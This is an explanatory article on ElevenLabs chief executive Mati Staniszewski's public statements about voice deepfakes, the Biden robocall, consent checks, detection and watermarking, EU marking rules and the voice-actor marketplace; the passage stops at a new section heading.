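# Mati Staniszewski's public statements on deepfakes and the future of voice AI

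## Who Staniszewski is, and how he described the deepfake risk before and after the Biden robocall

Mati Staniszewski is the co-founder and chief executive of ElevenLabs, a London-based company whose software reads text aloud. The software can also clone a particular person's voice, which means learning it from a recorded sample and then speaking any text in it. Authors use the company's voices for audiobooks, film-makers for dubbing and businesses for telephone agents. The same software can supply the voice for a deepfake, meaning AI-generated audio, images or video that pass for a real person's words or acts. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, and interviewers have pressed Staniszewski about deepfakes since then.

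Staniszewski grew up in Warsaw and had lived in Britain for more than a decade when Wanat (2024) profiled him for the news site Sifted in *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski on tackling deepfakes, working with Disney and raising $101m*. He began his career at the browser company Opera Software, according to a speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, a technology conference. At the asset manager BlackRock, he helped launch the Aladdin Wealth platform. He then became a deployment strategist at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and worked with governments and Fortune 500 companies, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Mati Staniszewski*, a 2026 conference biography.

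Staniszewski told the founding story at length in 2025 on *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of his investors. He met his co-founder, Piotr Dąbkowski, at high school in Warsaw. Years later, when Dąbkowski was at Google and Staniszewski at Palantir, they built weekend projects together, including a 2021 tool that analysed how people speak and gave them tips. Late that year, Dąbkowski and his girlfriend watched a film in Polish because she spoke no English. Foreign films on Polish television usually have a single narrator who reads every character's lines over the original soundtrack. Staniszewski called it "a horrible experience". He and Dąbkowski wanted viewers to hear each actor's own voice and delivery in Polish.

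Dubbing of that kind requires software to clone an actor's voice from a recording and use it to produce sentences the actor never spoke. Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that the model takes text and a voice as inputs and works out which characteristics of the voice to carry over, without engineers coding for sex or age. This process works whether or not the speaker agreed, so consent depends on rules about who may upload what, and those rules were limited in the product's first days.

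### The January 2023 beta

ElevenLabs had eight employees when it released a public beta in January 2023. Cloning a voice took a clean recording of a little over a minute. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were sharing clips in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the podcaster Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Vice, which reported the clips, tentatively linked them to ElevenLabs because a 4chan post with many of them also contained a link to the beta. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023), an Associated Press article, described political fakes from the same weeks in which Bill Gates appeared to say that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS and Biden appeared to give a speech attacking transgender people. The Biden video drew hundreds of thousands of views.

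The company replied on Twitter that, after a "crazy weekend", it saw its technology "being overwhelmingly applied to positive use" but also saw a growing number of cloning misuse cases. It said it could trace any clip to the user who made it, and that it was considering requiring payment details, checking identities or manually reviewing every clone. It began by requiring payment details. Until then, Lajka reported, anonymous users could clone voices for free. This somewhat weakens the tracing claim, because a clip could be traced to an account with no name attached.

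All of this came from the company, which did not answer requests for comment from Vice or the Associated Press. A year later, Staniszewski himself repeated the claim that good uses vastly outnumber bad ones and gave a figure to support it.

### The baseline and the robocall

Bloomberg interviewed Staniszewski in mid-January 2024 and published his answers the following week in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs...* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). He said that 99% of the uses ElevenLabs was seeing were "in a positive realm", that five of its 40 people handled content moderation, and that the company would remove audio that impersonated someone without permission.

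The 99% figure is hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. ElevenLabs said that month that its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous twelve months. If one percent of that audio were harmful, it would amount to a year of continuous speech, or roughly 800,000 clips the length of the Biden recording, which ran about 39 seconds after analysts removed its silences. This is only an illustration, since "use cases" may not mean hours of audio. Still, the share of good uses is a poor measure of harm when one short clip can reach a whole electorate.

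The company promised to remove impersonations, but its website at the time allowed clones of public figures, including politicians, as long as listeners could clearly tell that the clip was a parody.

The calls reached New Hampshire voters shortly before the state's presidential primary in late January. A clone of Biden's voice told them to skip the primary and save their votes for November. A spokesperson for the state's attorney general said the messages appeared to be an unlawful attempt to disrupt the election and suppress voters, and the office opened an investigation. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the audio was almost certainly made with ElevenLabs' software. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg anonymously that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. The company said publicly that it could not comment on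 specific incidents but took misuse "extremely seriously".

If the anonymous account is right, the tracing worked, but only after the calls had gone out. Removal, the remedy Staniszewski had offered a week earlier, works for a clip on a website but could not undo phone calls that voters had already answered.

### What he said afterwards

His tone had changed by the spring. In *ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones*, published in The Atlantic that May, Warzel (2024) pressed him over lunch in London about abuse of the product. Staniszewski said, "It's going to be a cat-and-mouse game. We need to be quick," and that the company needed to "brace the general public" for the fact that such technology exists. Warzel thought him sincere but found the answer inadequate, comparing an appeal to media literacy in 2024 to arriving at a battle with a musket.

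Staniszewski also told Warzel that ElevenLabs had two to three years to get ahead of the big technology companies in research, or it would find it very hard to compete. Meta and OpenAI had built voice tools by then but had so far declined to release them broadly, saying they were not yet sure how to do so responsibly. Their caution also gave ElevenLabs a commercial opening. Catching abusers quickly and releasing products quickly are different aims, and a small company has to staff both from the same few dozen people.

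The interview with Wanat, which Sifted published on 31 July 2024, contains his fullest statement on the size of the problem. He called deepfakes "a big problem on the horizon" and expected both deepfakes and scams to grow. He thought they came from cloning done with open-source software, which anyone can download and run without supervision, and with commercial models from "countries that don't really care about the data or the rules". At ElevenLabs, by contrast, he said "we're seeing less and less use cases", evidently meaning cases of misuse. He gave no figure to compare with January's 99%.

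Staniszewski would not discuss particular incidents with Wanat, including the Biden robocall, and she noted that ElevenLabs had never admitted a part in it. He defended the company in general terms, saying there was "a big question mark" over who had created that year's fakes, and "even when sometimes we're associated with these cases, it's not us". He may plausibly have meant only cases like one from a week earlier, when a video on X claimed that ElevenLabs' software had produced a call from Biden to Kamala Harris, which the company denied. If he also meant the robocall, his statement conflicts with Pindrop's finding and with the reported suspension of the account. Because he would not discuss individual cases, it is unclear whether he did.

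Wanat found Staniszewski "polished" and thought his press department had surely approved his rounded answers. Small shifts in his wording may therefore reflect preparation as much as a change of mind.

Staniszewski's statements in January and July differ largely in emphasis. The 99% figure described how people used ElevenLabs, while his remark about a growing problem referred to the whole industry, so both can be true. The substantive change was in what he thought his own company could achieve. In January he pointed to moderators and removals. By July he was arguing that the problem would persist whatever ElevenLabs did because people could clone voices elsewhere, which, if true, leaves part of the work to others.

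There was already good evidence for Staniszewski's point about other tools. In February 2023 the Associated Press used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence within minutes. But the Biden robocall, the best-known audio deepfake of 2024, doesn't fit his account well, because the analysis linked it to a commercial product from London with a moderation team and a tracing system.

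In the 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, deepfakes took up a few minutes of a long and friendly conversation. Asked about impersonation, Staniszewski first described the company's ability to trace audio to an account, then its moderation against fraud and scams, and then detection across the industry. He had used "cat and mouse" in 2024 for the contest with abusers in general, but here he used it for the difficulty of building detectors that keep up with open-source models. He also looked further ahead than before, to a time when people might authenticate humans as well as AI, with a phone confirming that the real Mati is making the call. That idea assumes convincing fakes will be common, rather than a one percent remainder that five moderators could handle.

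### Farid's charge of recklessness

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, has criticised ElevenLabs since the first wave of abuse. "The damage is done," he told Lajka in February 2023, arguing that tracking down the creators would not undo the harm. For instance, a fake recording of a chief executive announcing poor profits could move the stock market whether or not somebody later identified the culprit. More broadly, he complained that companies seemed to put a powerful tool on the internet first and "see what happens next".

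He was harsher by May 2024. He told Warzel that the safeguards ElevenLabs had added were "half-assed", an attempt to deal with safety only after people had been harmed. "They were reckless in the way they deployed the technology," he said. He thought the company could have released it much more safely, though with somewhat less success.

Staniszewski's answers from the same period do not really address Farid's question, which was why the tool had been made public in that state. The cat-and-mouse game he described is what happens after a tool is public. His argument about open source comes closer. If free software could do the same thing within weeks, a more careful launch by ElevenLabs would only have delayed the harm. But delay has value, and so does making misuse harder. An anonymous prankster can use a free website and a one-minute sample more easily than he can find, install and run a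 model. Warzel also judged that no other widely available audio software sounded as good at the time, so people looking for a convincing fake had a reason to prefer ElevenLabs.

Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital that tracing had been a big part of the company's approach "from the start", and the record supports him on this point. In its first public reply to the abuse, in January 2023, ElevenLabs said it could do such tracing. Payment details, which made the tracing more useful, came only after the abuse, and Farid objected to that sequence.

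In 2025 Staniszewski described safety as a "trade-off" between making the technology useful to good actors and limiting bad ones. He said the company spent more time on safety as it took the lead in new products such as conversational agents. He mentioned work with Berkeley on detection but did not name any researcher. Farid described the choice similarly, saying that a safer launch would have been less effective for the company. They disagree about whether the balance ElevenLabs chose in 2023 was acceptable.

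### Whom he holds responsible

In July 2024, Staniszewski accepted that a company with growing influence bears responsibility for how its technology spreads. But he told Wanat that some providers and distributors, and some companies abroad, had no controls at all. He asked how anyone could create "a level playing field", and his answer was "a big input from regulations and public institutions". Market leaders that already pay for safeguards often take this position, since rules that bind everyone impose the same expense on their rivals. The position is also reasonable, because voluntary restraint does nothing about the firms that decline to exercise it.

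A year later he sounded less keen. When Sequoia Capital's host asked about the drawbacks of building a company in Europe, Staniszewski said he thought the EU AI Act was one of the things slowing the continent down. He ranked it second, behind the shortage of experienced founders to learn from.

Staniszewski's two remarks are in tension, though not necessarily a reversal. In 2024 he was talking about deepfakes and competitors without controls, and in 2025 about growth, and a person can want strict rules on impersonation while thinking a broad AI law clumsy. But the Act is a large part of what European public institutions have supplied, and it also applies to his company. Dina (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* that the company's synthetic audio had to carry a machine-readable mark by 2 December 2026. Staniszewski did not tell Sequoia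 Capital which parts of the Act he would drop.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, putting safety ahead of growth even at a cost. ElevenLabs was not one of the four. It reported 800 employees that month, 20 times as many as in January 2024 (ElevenLabs, 2026). On 6 October, Staniszewski spoke at the company's first India Summit, in Bengaluru. He said that sounding human was "just the first step" and that AI also had to "follow guardrails" (*ElevenLabs targets voice AI service in 22 Indian languages, says CEO*, Business Standard, 2026).

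The next day, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) attributed a firmer view to him in a Malayalam report. Its headline means roughly that AI needs safety checks, not control. According to the newspaper's summary, Staniszewski thinks companies should pause or slow the deployment of a technology if it proves unsafe. These are a journalist's words in translation, so they can't support fine distinctions. The Malayalam word for "control" can also mean "regulation", and an alternative headline for the same article says he called for a pause in development, which is a much larger demand than a pause in deployment.

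Even on the cautious reading, this puts more of the burden on companies than his 2024 appeal to governments did. It is also conditional, whereas the four labs endorsed a slower pace outright, so much depends on who carries out the check and when. In January 2023, ElevenLabs saw misuse rising within days of its launch and kept cloning available to anyone who gave payment details. That might count as slowing deployment, but hardly as pausing it. A check before the launch would have been closer to what Farid was asking for.

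## How he proposes to stop, trace and label fake voices

ElevenLabs can stop a fake from being made only by refusing to clone the voice or to read out a particular text in it. It can also keep a record of who made each file and help outsiders recognise the audio later. Staniszewski tends to start with tracing and recognition, which help mainly once the audio is out.

### Checks before the audio exists

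ElevenLabs tests for a speaker's consent with a "Voice CAPTCHA". According to the company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the user reads a newly generated script aloud, and software compares that live recording with the uploaded sample. Someone with only an old recording of the speaker should fail, because the script is new each time. Warzel had to pass several of these tests when he cloned his own voice for The Atlantic in 2024.

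It is less clear which clones require the test. Wanat wrote in July 2024 that ElevenLabs had introduced extra verification for people who wanted a high-quality voice, which suggests that quicker clones faced a lighter check or none.

Other companies' practices varied widely that year. The voice generator LOVO asked users to confirm that they had the speaker's permission but did not seem to verify it, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. The AI video company Synthesia was much stricter, by its own account. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, spoke beside Staniszewski at a London conference in April 2024 and said that users had to verify their identity and give consent, so nobody could clone a person from a YouTube video. Sloan (2024) reported his remarks in Fortune's *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content*.

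The blocked voices list gives famous people a second layer of protection. Software screens each uploaded sample and should reject the voices of officials, candidates and celebrities. ElevenLabs introduced the list after the Biden robocall, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that journalists could still clone Biden's voice with the company's tool. The company says it now expands the list as new elections approach, so that early test can't show how well the current version works. Even a perfect list of famous voices wouldn't protect a voter's grandson or a candidate for a town council, who depend on the consent test.

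Moderation begins when the user types text for the voice to read. Staniszewski told TIME in October 2025 that ElevenLabs moderated both text and voices and looked for fraud, scams and risks to children (Pillay, 2025, *ElevenLabs CEO Mati Staniszewski on Darth Vader, Competition and Preventing Misuse*). Automated systems can block some material before the software speaks it. They also classify finished audio so that staff can review it.

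The robocall would have been hard for a text filter to catch. Telling people to save their vote for November reads like ordinary, if bad, political advice, and most of the fraud was in faking the president's voice. A filter would have to consider whose voice was speaking as well as the words.

### Tracing and deterrence

At the Fortune conference, Staniszewski repeated the company's tracing claim and said it also invested in "know-your-customer" checks, which tie accounts to real people. He began with tracing again in 2025, in his answers to Sequoia Capital and to Pillay. The company's 2026 list of safeguards starts with the blocked voices list and the Voice CAPTCHA and ends with tracing. The order may not mean much, because the list appears in an article about elections, where it makes sense to begin with politicians' voices.

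Piotr Dąbkowski argued in September 2024 that tracing can prevent harm by deterring misuse. He told TIME, which has a technology agreement with ElevenLabs, that because the company could trace every file and required a credit card for cloning, "it's like using a gun that is connected to the internet". The comparison is apt, but tracing deters only users who expect somebody to check. Whoever made the Biden recording had presumably paid by card, and that did not deter them.

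ElevenLabs also controls the records, so outsiders depend on it being willing to search them and share what it finds. Murphy and colleagues reported that it was unclear whether the company had given payment details to the New Hampshire authorities.

### The classifier and the Biden robocall

Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a free classifier that lets anyone upload a clip and get an estimate of whether the company's software made it. In its launch post, ElevenLabs presented the tool as a way to help prevent misinformation by making the source of a recording easier to assess.

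Such a tool can fail badly, as it did with the robocall. Bloomberg's reporters received a copy of the recording from the state attorney general's office on 22 January 2024 and ran it through the classifier, which gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Other detection tools flagged the recording as a deepfake but couldn't identify which software had produced it.

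Pindrop's researchers removed the background noise and silences from the audio and cut the rest into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds each. They then compared it with a database of samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems, and the comparison pointed to ElevenLabs. Short segments presumably help because each can be compared separately, so a few noisy patches need not spoil the result. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned version through ElevenLabs' classifier, it got an 84% match.

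The voice and the words were the same both times, so the jump from 2% to 84% came from the condition of the recording. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, Pindrop's founder, said that only recordings of the phone call were available for immediate analysis. These had lost some metadata, and their wavelengths were harder to detect. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and a voter's recording adds noise. This can remove the fine detail that distinguishes one speech system from another. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum indicated that the classifier could not detect the company's own audio without the raw file, which the target of a fake phone call doesn't have.

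Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, got a result that fits less well. He ran a copy through the same classifier and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. Bloomberg did not report his score, and his copy may have been cleaner than the reporters'. In any case, a voter who had just picked up the phone could not have used the tool.

ElevenLabs' published accuracy figures apply to much easier conditions. *Audio detector*, a documentation page, reports that the classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified files. It therefore misses one in five of the company's own clips. Of the clips it flags, 99 in 100 came from ElevenLabs, but precision depends on how common such clips were in the test.

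If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, the two figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.8% of all other recordings. A newsroom that checked 10,000 unmodified clips, 100 of them from ElevenLabs, would then get about 80 correct flags and 80 false ones, so only about half the flagged clips would be from ElevenLabs.

Independent detectors face a similar trade-off. In an NPR test published by Michigan Public (2024), the detection company AI or Not released an updated model after learning which provider had made the fake clips. The new version caught most of them but also mistook more real voices for AI. NPR's accuracy figures covered only English, and detectors need real and fake samples from every language they are meant to handle.

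AI or Not's improvement gives ElevenLabs a reason to share its technology with outside detectors. Staniszewski told Pillay that the company was working with Oxford, Berkeley, the detection company Reality Defender and the American and British AI safety institutes to give other organisations a classifier. In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced research on voice AI safety with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. By July it was also helping Reality Defender strengthen the real-time tools that large businesses and governments use. Real-time detection is most relevant to phone fraud because it could warn a listener during the call.

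This cooperation helps less with open-source software, which Dąbkowski called the larger concern. Detection companies can download a public model and train their detectors on its output, but users can alter the model afterwards.

ElevenLabs now calls its public classifier a "legacy tool" that works only on audio from the company's older text-to-speech models. Even so, in July 2026 it was planning to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use the classifier alongside other detection tools.

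### Marking fakes, marking real speech and identifying callers

Labels avoid some of this guesswork because software or a device attaches them when it makes the recording. Staniszewski has proposed several kinds. At the Fortune conference in April 2024, he said he wanted to watermark "what's real content" as well as AI audio. A reporter asked about a fake clip of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, criticising pro-Palestinian marches, which had gone viral the previous November. Staniszewski replied that people should have tools to tell quickly what is AI-generated, and that Khan should be able to send a message that others could verify as real.

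In May he reportedly told The Atlantic that watermarks on synthetic voices were the "true solution", though Business Insider's *Here's the 'true solution' to the problem of audio deepfakes* (2024), the source for this, quotes only that phrase and paraphrases the rest. In 2025 he suggested to Sequoia Capital that phones might authenticate the human caller. TechCrunch's notes on his interview at its conference that October list watermarking, AI detection and device authentication together. He had already proposed marking real speech before he called marking synthetic speech the true solution, so he has not really moved from one idea to the next.

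Watermarks on synthetic voices are useful to the extent that companies generating speech add them and listeners have a detector that can read them all. Business Insider pointed out that ElevenLabs' watermark would need other companies' cooperation, and mentioned that ElevenLabs had signed an accord on election deepfakes with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Companies that profit from scams have no reason to join, and anyone running open-source software at home can switch the watermark off.

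Real speech can be marked without forgers' cooperation. Khan's office could sign a recording with a secret digital key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Extending this to everyday recordings would take much more work, because phone makers would have to build signing into their devices, editing software would have to preserve the signatures, and social networks would have to display them. Until most real recordings were signed, a missing signature would prove very little, and genuine footage from an old phone might look suspect.

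Authenticating callers would require phone makers to confirm who is using the device, and networks to pass that confirmation to the person being called. Under such a system, voters in New Hampshire would have seen no proof that Biden was calling. But campaigns often send recorded messages through automated dialling services, so a genuine message from Biden might have arrived without proof too. Confirming the caller's identity would also do little to show whether the voice is real, because someone with an authenticated phone could still play a cloned voice down the line.

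If Staniszewski is right that abuse comes increasingly from open-source and foreign tools, that is a reason to mark real speech rather than fakes, because an ElevenLabs watermark can't identify audio made with those tools. But a watermark could have established the robocall's origin much faster if it had survived the phone line.

### SynthID, from June 2026

In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to audio it generates. The software hides a pattern at frequencies that the existing sound masks, so people can't hear it. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, the company's announcement, Fletcher writes that each file gets its own pattern, which survives compression, cropping and changes of speed, and that nobody can copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. If people could copy it, a politician caught on a genuine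 tape could have someone add the mark to make the tape look AI-generated.

ElevenLabs also uses C2PA credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin. People can strip these from a file along with the rest of its metadata, and Fletcher hopes to use the watermark to reattach them.

Much of what happens to a clip online is compression or cropping. A phone call limits the audio to a narrow band of frequencies and often adds a second microphone, and Fletcher does not list that combination among the things SynthID survives. Google DeepMind (2024) also wrote that the technique "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries", although it can make misuse harder.

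ElevenLabs first watermarked text-to-speech audio from free users. That was an odd choice if the aim was to catch impersonation, because the company had restricted cloning to paying customers after the abuse of 2023. It planned to extend watermarking to every subscription and audio product during July 2026, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. Audio it generated before June, more than three years' worth, has no watermark.

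Few tools can read the watermarks. ElevenLabs' detector recognises only the company's own, and ElevenLabs' documentation stated in late November 2026 that no other platform could detect them. In August 2026, ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* acknowledged that even Google's checkers could not yet read ElevenLabs' version of SynthID. In November, Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* named OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose content Google's public detector recognises, with Apple to follow soon, but did not mention ElevenLabs.

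Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, had made the same objection to Google's detector when it worked mainly on Google's own output. Google's partnerships since then suggest that companies can share a detector when they agree to. For now, a journalist with a suspicious clip has to try several tools. Even if all the results are negative, the clip could have come from open-source software or from ElevenLabs' own website, which offers some models from other companies and generally does not watermark their output.

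### The EU duty to mark synthetic audio

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The EU published its amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). On 2 December, Gábor reported in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Index, that the rules had taken effect.

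The duty partly creates the level playing field that Staniszewski wanted in 2024, because his commercial rivals in Europe now have to mark their audio too. But the duty is much harder to enforce against an anonymous person running an altered open-source model.

The law requires more than an inaudible signal. According to the European Commission, marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. ElevenLabs can cite its own tests of SynthID as evidence of robustness and reliability. Interoperability will be harder to argue while only the company's own detector reads its marks.

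Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Synthesia and Resemble.ai, another voice-cloning company. ElevenLabs was not on the European Commission's list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities assess each case.

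If ElevenLabs finished the rollout planned for July, it had a workable system for marking its own models' output before the December deadline. It is less clear whether the models it offers from other companies comply. Their output lacks a watermark, but another machine-readable mark, such as a C2PA credential, might satisfy the rule. The legal duty may also fall on the model's developer, on ElevenLabs or on both, depending on which counts as the provider.

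## What he says voice actors gain and lose

Consent checks and watermarks mainly address copying voices without permission. Staniszewski argues that actors who are willing to give permission can license a clone of their voice, earn money whenever somebody uses it, and reach audiences in languages they don't speak.

He explained this on stage with Jennifer Li of the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in ElevenLabs. In *Where you build is who you are*, Li (2025) recounts his example of a deep Spanish voice that did poorly in Spain but became one of ElevenLabs' top three voices worldwide once the company made it available in English. Li comments that in an earlier era the man's voice would have been limited to his own language.

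He gains from this, but some of those English jobs might otherwise have gone to English-speaking narrators. A narrator can read only one book at a time, while a clone can read thousands at once in dozens of languages. The most popular voices can therefore take a very large share of the work.

Staniszewski has said much less about the people who lose work. Li writes that he wanted to learn how AI could "enhance rather than replace creative work", but the wording is hers. The subject did not come up in his 2025 conversation with Sequoia Capital. It is also absent from the published chapter headings for *The Future of Voice AI*, the No Priors podcast he joined in December 2025, though the headings may not cover everything discussed.

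Staniszewski told Sequoia Capital about an author who tested the software in late 2022 by pasting his whole book into a text box meant for something the length of a tweet. Most audiobook platforms banned AI narration at the time, but the one he used mistook the recording for human narration, and the audiobook got great reviews. Staniszewski described this as the company's first small viral moment, but it also meant the author got an audiobook without hiring a narrator.

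In May 2024, Warzel described ElevenLabs' licensing ambition, which dismayed professional actors, as "a sort of Spotify of voices". In late 2025, Staniszewski told Li that the company had almost 10,000 voices and had paid $10 million to the people behind them.

### How the voice marketplace works

To list a voice, a person uploads a "Professional Voice Clone", the most faithful kind ElevenLabs offers, and the company verifies the speaker. The owner then chooses a price tier, the permitted uses and how much notice they must give before withdrawing the voice. Staff check the voice for child safety problems, hate speech, references to celebrities and breaches of the naming rules before customers can find it.

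When another customer generates audio with the voice, the owner earns an amount that depends on usage and the chosen terms. The customer gets a commercial licence at no extra charge. Owners can later change their terms, restrict uses or remove the voice, but removal takes effect only after a notice period of up to two years. A long notice period presumably attracts customers who need the same narrator for a series. But an actor who regrets offering a voice may have to wait to remove it, and removal can hardly take back audiobooks already on sale.

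Customers can also upload a recording and search for similar voices. An advertising agency could do this with a recording of an actor it used to hire. An actor who refuses to list their voice can therefore still face competition from a close match.

Famous people get tighter control over their voices. In November 2025 ElevenLabs launched a separate "Iconic Marketplace", where companies must request approval to use a voice such as Michael Caine's, according to Speech Technology's *ElevenLabs Partners with Iconic Hollywood Actors*. Its catalogue of more than 25 figures also includes people who have died, such as Maya Angelou and Alan Turing.

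### What the marketplace has paid

The library paid contributors more than $1 million in its first year, according to Publishers Weekly's *PW Studio Spotlight on ElevenLabs* (2025). ElevenLabs put the total at $11 million in November 2025 and over $22 million six months later, when more than 10,400 people were earning money. Staniszewski repeated the $22 million figure on stage in Paris in 2026.

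In its November announcement, ElevenLabs reported $11 million in payments and a library of more than 10,000 voices. That is about $1,100 per voice since payments began, and less in a typical year. The rate of payment was much higher over the next six months, when another $11 million shared among 10,400 people came to about $1,060 each, or $176 a month.

Few people are likely to earn close to that average. Some contributors made up to $10,000 a month, according to Novyny.LIVE's *How did the authors of AI voices for ElevenLabs earn more*, which drew on a company blog post from when the total was $5 million. If 100 people had earned that much in each of the latest six months, they would have taken $6 million of the $11 million, leaving the other 10,300 with about $80 a month each. The real distribution could be more equal than this, or less. Averages per voice also don't show what each person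 earns, because one person can list several voices.

ElevenLabs' success stories give examples of what top earners can gain. Jessica Anne Bogart, an actor in animated series, earned more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting combined, and customers who found her clone also booked her for live sessions. Simon Patrick, who publishes his daughter's novels, makes a full-time living from his clone. His daughter's clone earned enough for her to leave her day job and write. Brad Barlow, a radio host in Idaho, has 20 voices on the platform.

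The company chose these people, so they can't represent the other 10,400. Only Bogart is introduced as a professional actor. Money paid to a publisher, a novelist and a radio host is income for people with good voices, but it doesn't compensate a narrator who no longer gets commissions.

The payments are small compared with the company's revenue. In TNW's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*, Staniszewski put annual recurring revenue at $300 million at the end of 2025. His host in Paris put it near $600 million by the time they spoke, and he did not dispute that. Payments of $11 million in six months equal roughly 4% to 7% of revenue at those rates. That percentage isn't a royalty rate, since customers also pay for products that use no listed voice.

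### How much work actors have lost

Total payments to actors for their voice clones don't account for the commissions that customers no longer offer. ElevenLabs' own marketing gives some idea of the trade-off, saying that independent authors can produce an audiobook with a marketplace voice for under $100 in credits. Conventional production would have cost Patrick more than $3,000 per title.

If the clone's owner receives $20 of that $100, the owner would need 150 AI audiobooks to match one $3,000 commission. Narrators as a group would gain only if fewer than one in 150 of those books would otherwise have had a human reader. The true threshold is higher, because part of the $3,000 pays for editing and studio time, and a clone's owner does no work on each new book. Even so, the argument depends heavily on most AI audiobooks being books that nobody would have paid a person to record. That was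 apparently true of Patrick's, but it is much less likely to be true for a publisher with a narration budget.

Surveys give a rough idea of the losses. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2025) reported that nearly 15% of voice actors had lost work to synthetic voices. By 2026, the share who had "knowingly" lost work was 21%, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), a press release whose headline still uses the older figure.

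NAVA, an advocacy group rather than a union, did not survey a random sample. According to its report *The State of Voiceover* (2026), it collected 1,379 responses in January and February 2026 through social media, voice-acting groups on Facebook and its own contact list. Actors worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, but people who had already left the profession were less likely to see the survey. Many losses are also hard to notice. Some respondents learned of theirs from a client or by hearing a synthetic version of their own voice, but actors who simply aren't invited to audition get no such clue.

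The British actors' union Equity contributed to a report that combined surveys of several creative professions from 2023 to 2025. The Stage's *On the brink* describes job losses and falling incomes that the report attributes directly to generative AI. The surveys cover generative AI in general, so they can't show how much of the loss came from ElevenLabs.

Voice actors at the start of their careers may also lose out. The Australian Association of Voice Actors' *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026) argues that many successful actors learned their craft on regional radio, corporate videos, e-learning and on-hold messages. It says AI has already taken many of these jobs and is now taking expensive advertising work too. Barlow uses ElevenLabs for nearly all the audio he produces at his station, including commercials and promos. He says it helps people who have no staff, and he might never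 have hired anyone without it. But when stations like his generate their own voices, beginners have fewer places to practise.

In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60% of respondents said they would be open to an ethically created synthetic version of their voice. This supports Staniszewski's belief that many actors would license a clone on the right terms, but it doesn't show whether the income would replace what they lose.

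### Training data and the narrators' lawsuit

The marketplace pays people when customers use their clones. Staniszewski has avoided the question of whether ElevenLabs paid the people whose recordings trained its underlying models. When Wanat asked about data in July 2024, Staniszewski said that some research elements affected quality and "we decided that it's better not to share". This commercial reason for secrecy leaves open whether the speakers had agreed to the use of their recordings.

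He has been more willing to describe what happens to recordings once the company has them. He told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that good audio was scarce and often lacked an accurate transcript. Voice coaches therefore trained workers to label emotion and delivery, then reviewed the results. By 2026 more than 1,000 contractors were labelling audio. Warzel reported that an early model inserted applause after pauses because it had learned from talks given to live audiences, but he did not report who had supplied those recordings.

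Four weeks after Wanat's interview appeared, two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had cloned their voices without consent or payment and let customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free, according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). US copyright law doesn't protect the sound of a voice. The narrators instead claimed misappropriation and violation of their right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity. They also alleged that, in obtaining its recordings, the company had got around technical locks on copyrighted works and removed information identifying the rights holders.

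The court never decided whether they were right, because the two sides settled after mediation in August 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). The blog counted it as the first settlement among 48 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The case closed in early November, within days of Li's article praising ElevenLabs for working with the creative industry. A settlement is not an admission, and companies often settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. But settling also meant ElevenLabs didn't have to answer in court the question Staniszewski had declined to answer over brunch.

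He took a more open approach to music. He told Li that it took 18 months to reach a workable agreement with record labels, which allowed ElevenLabs to build a licensed music model. He has not made a comparable public claim about the recordings behind the company's early speech models. In Paris, he complained that other companies keep trying to "distil" ElevenLabs' data, which generally means training a rival model on the output of ElevenLabs' models.

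### AILAS and proof of consent

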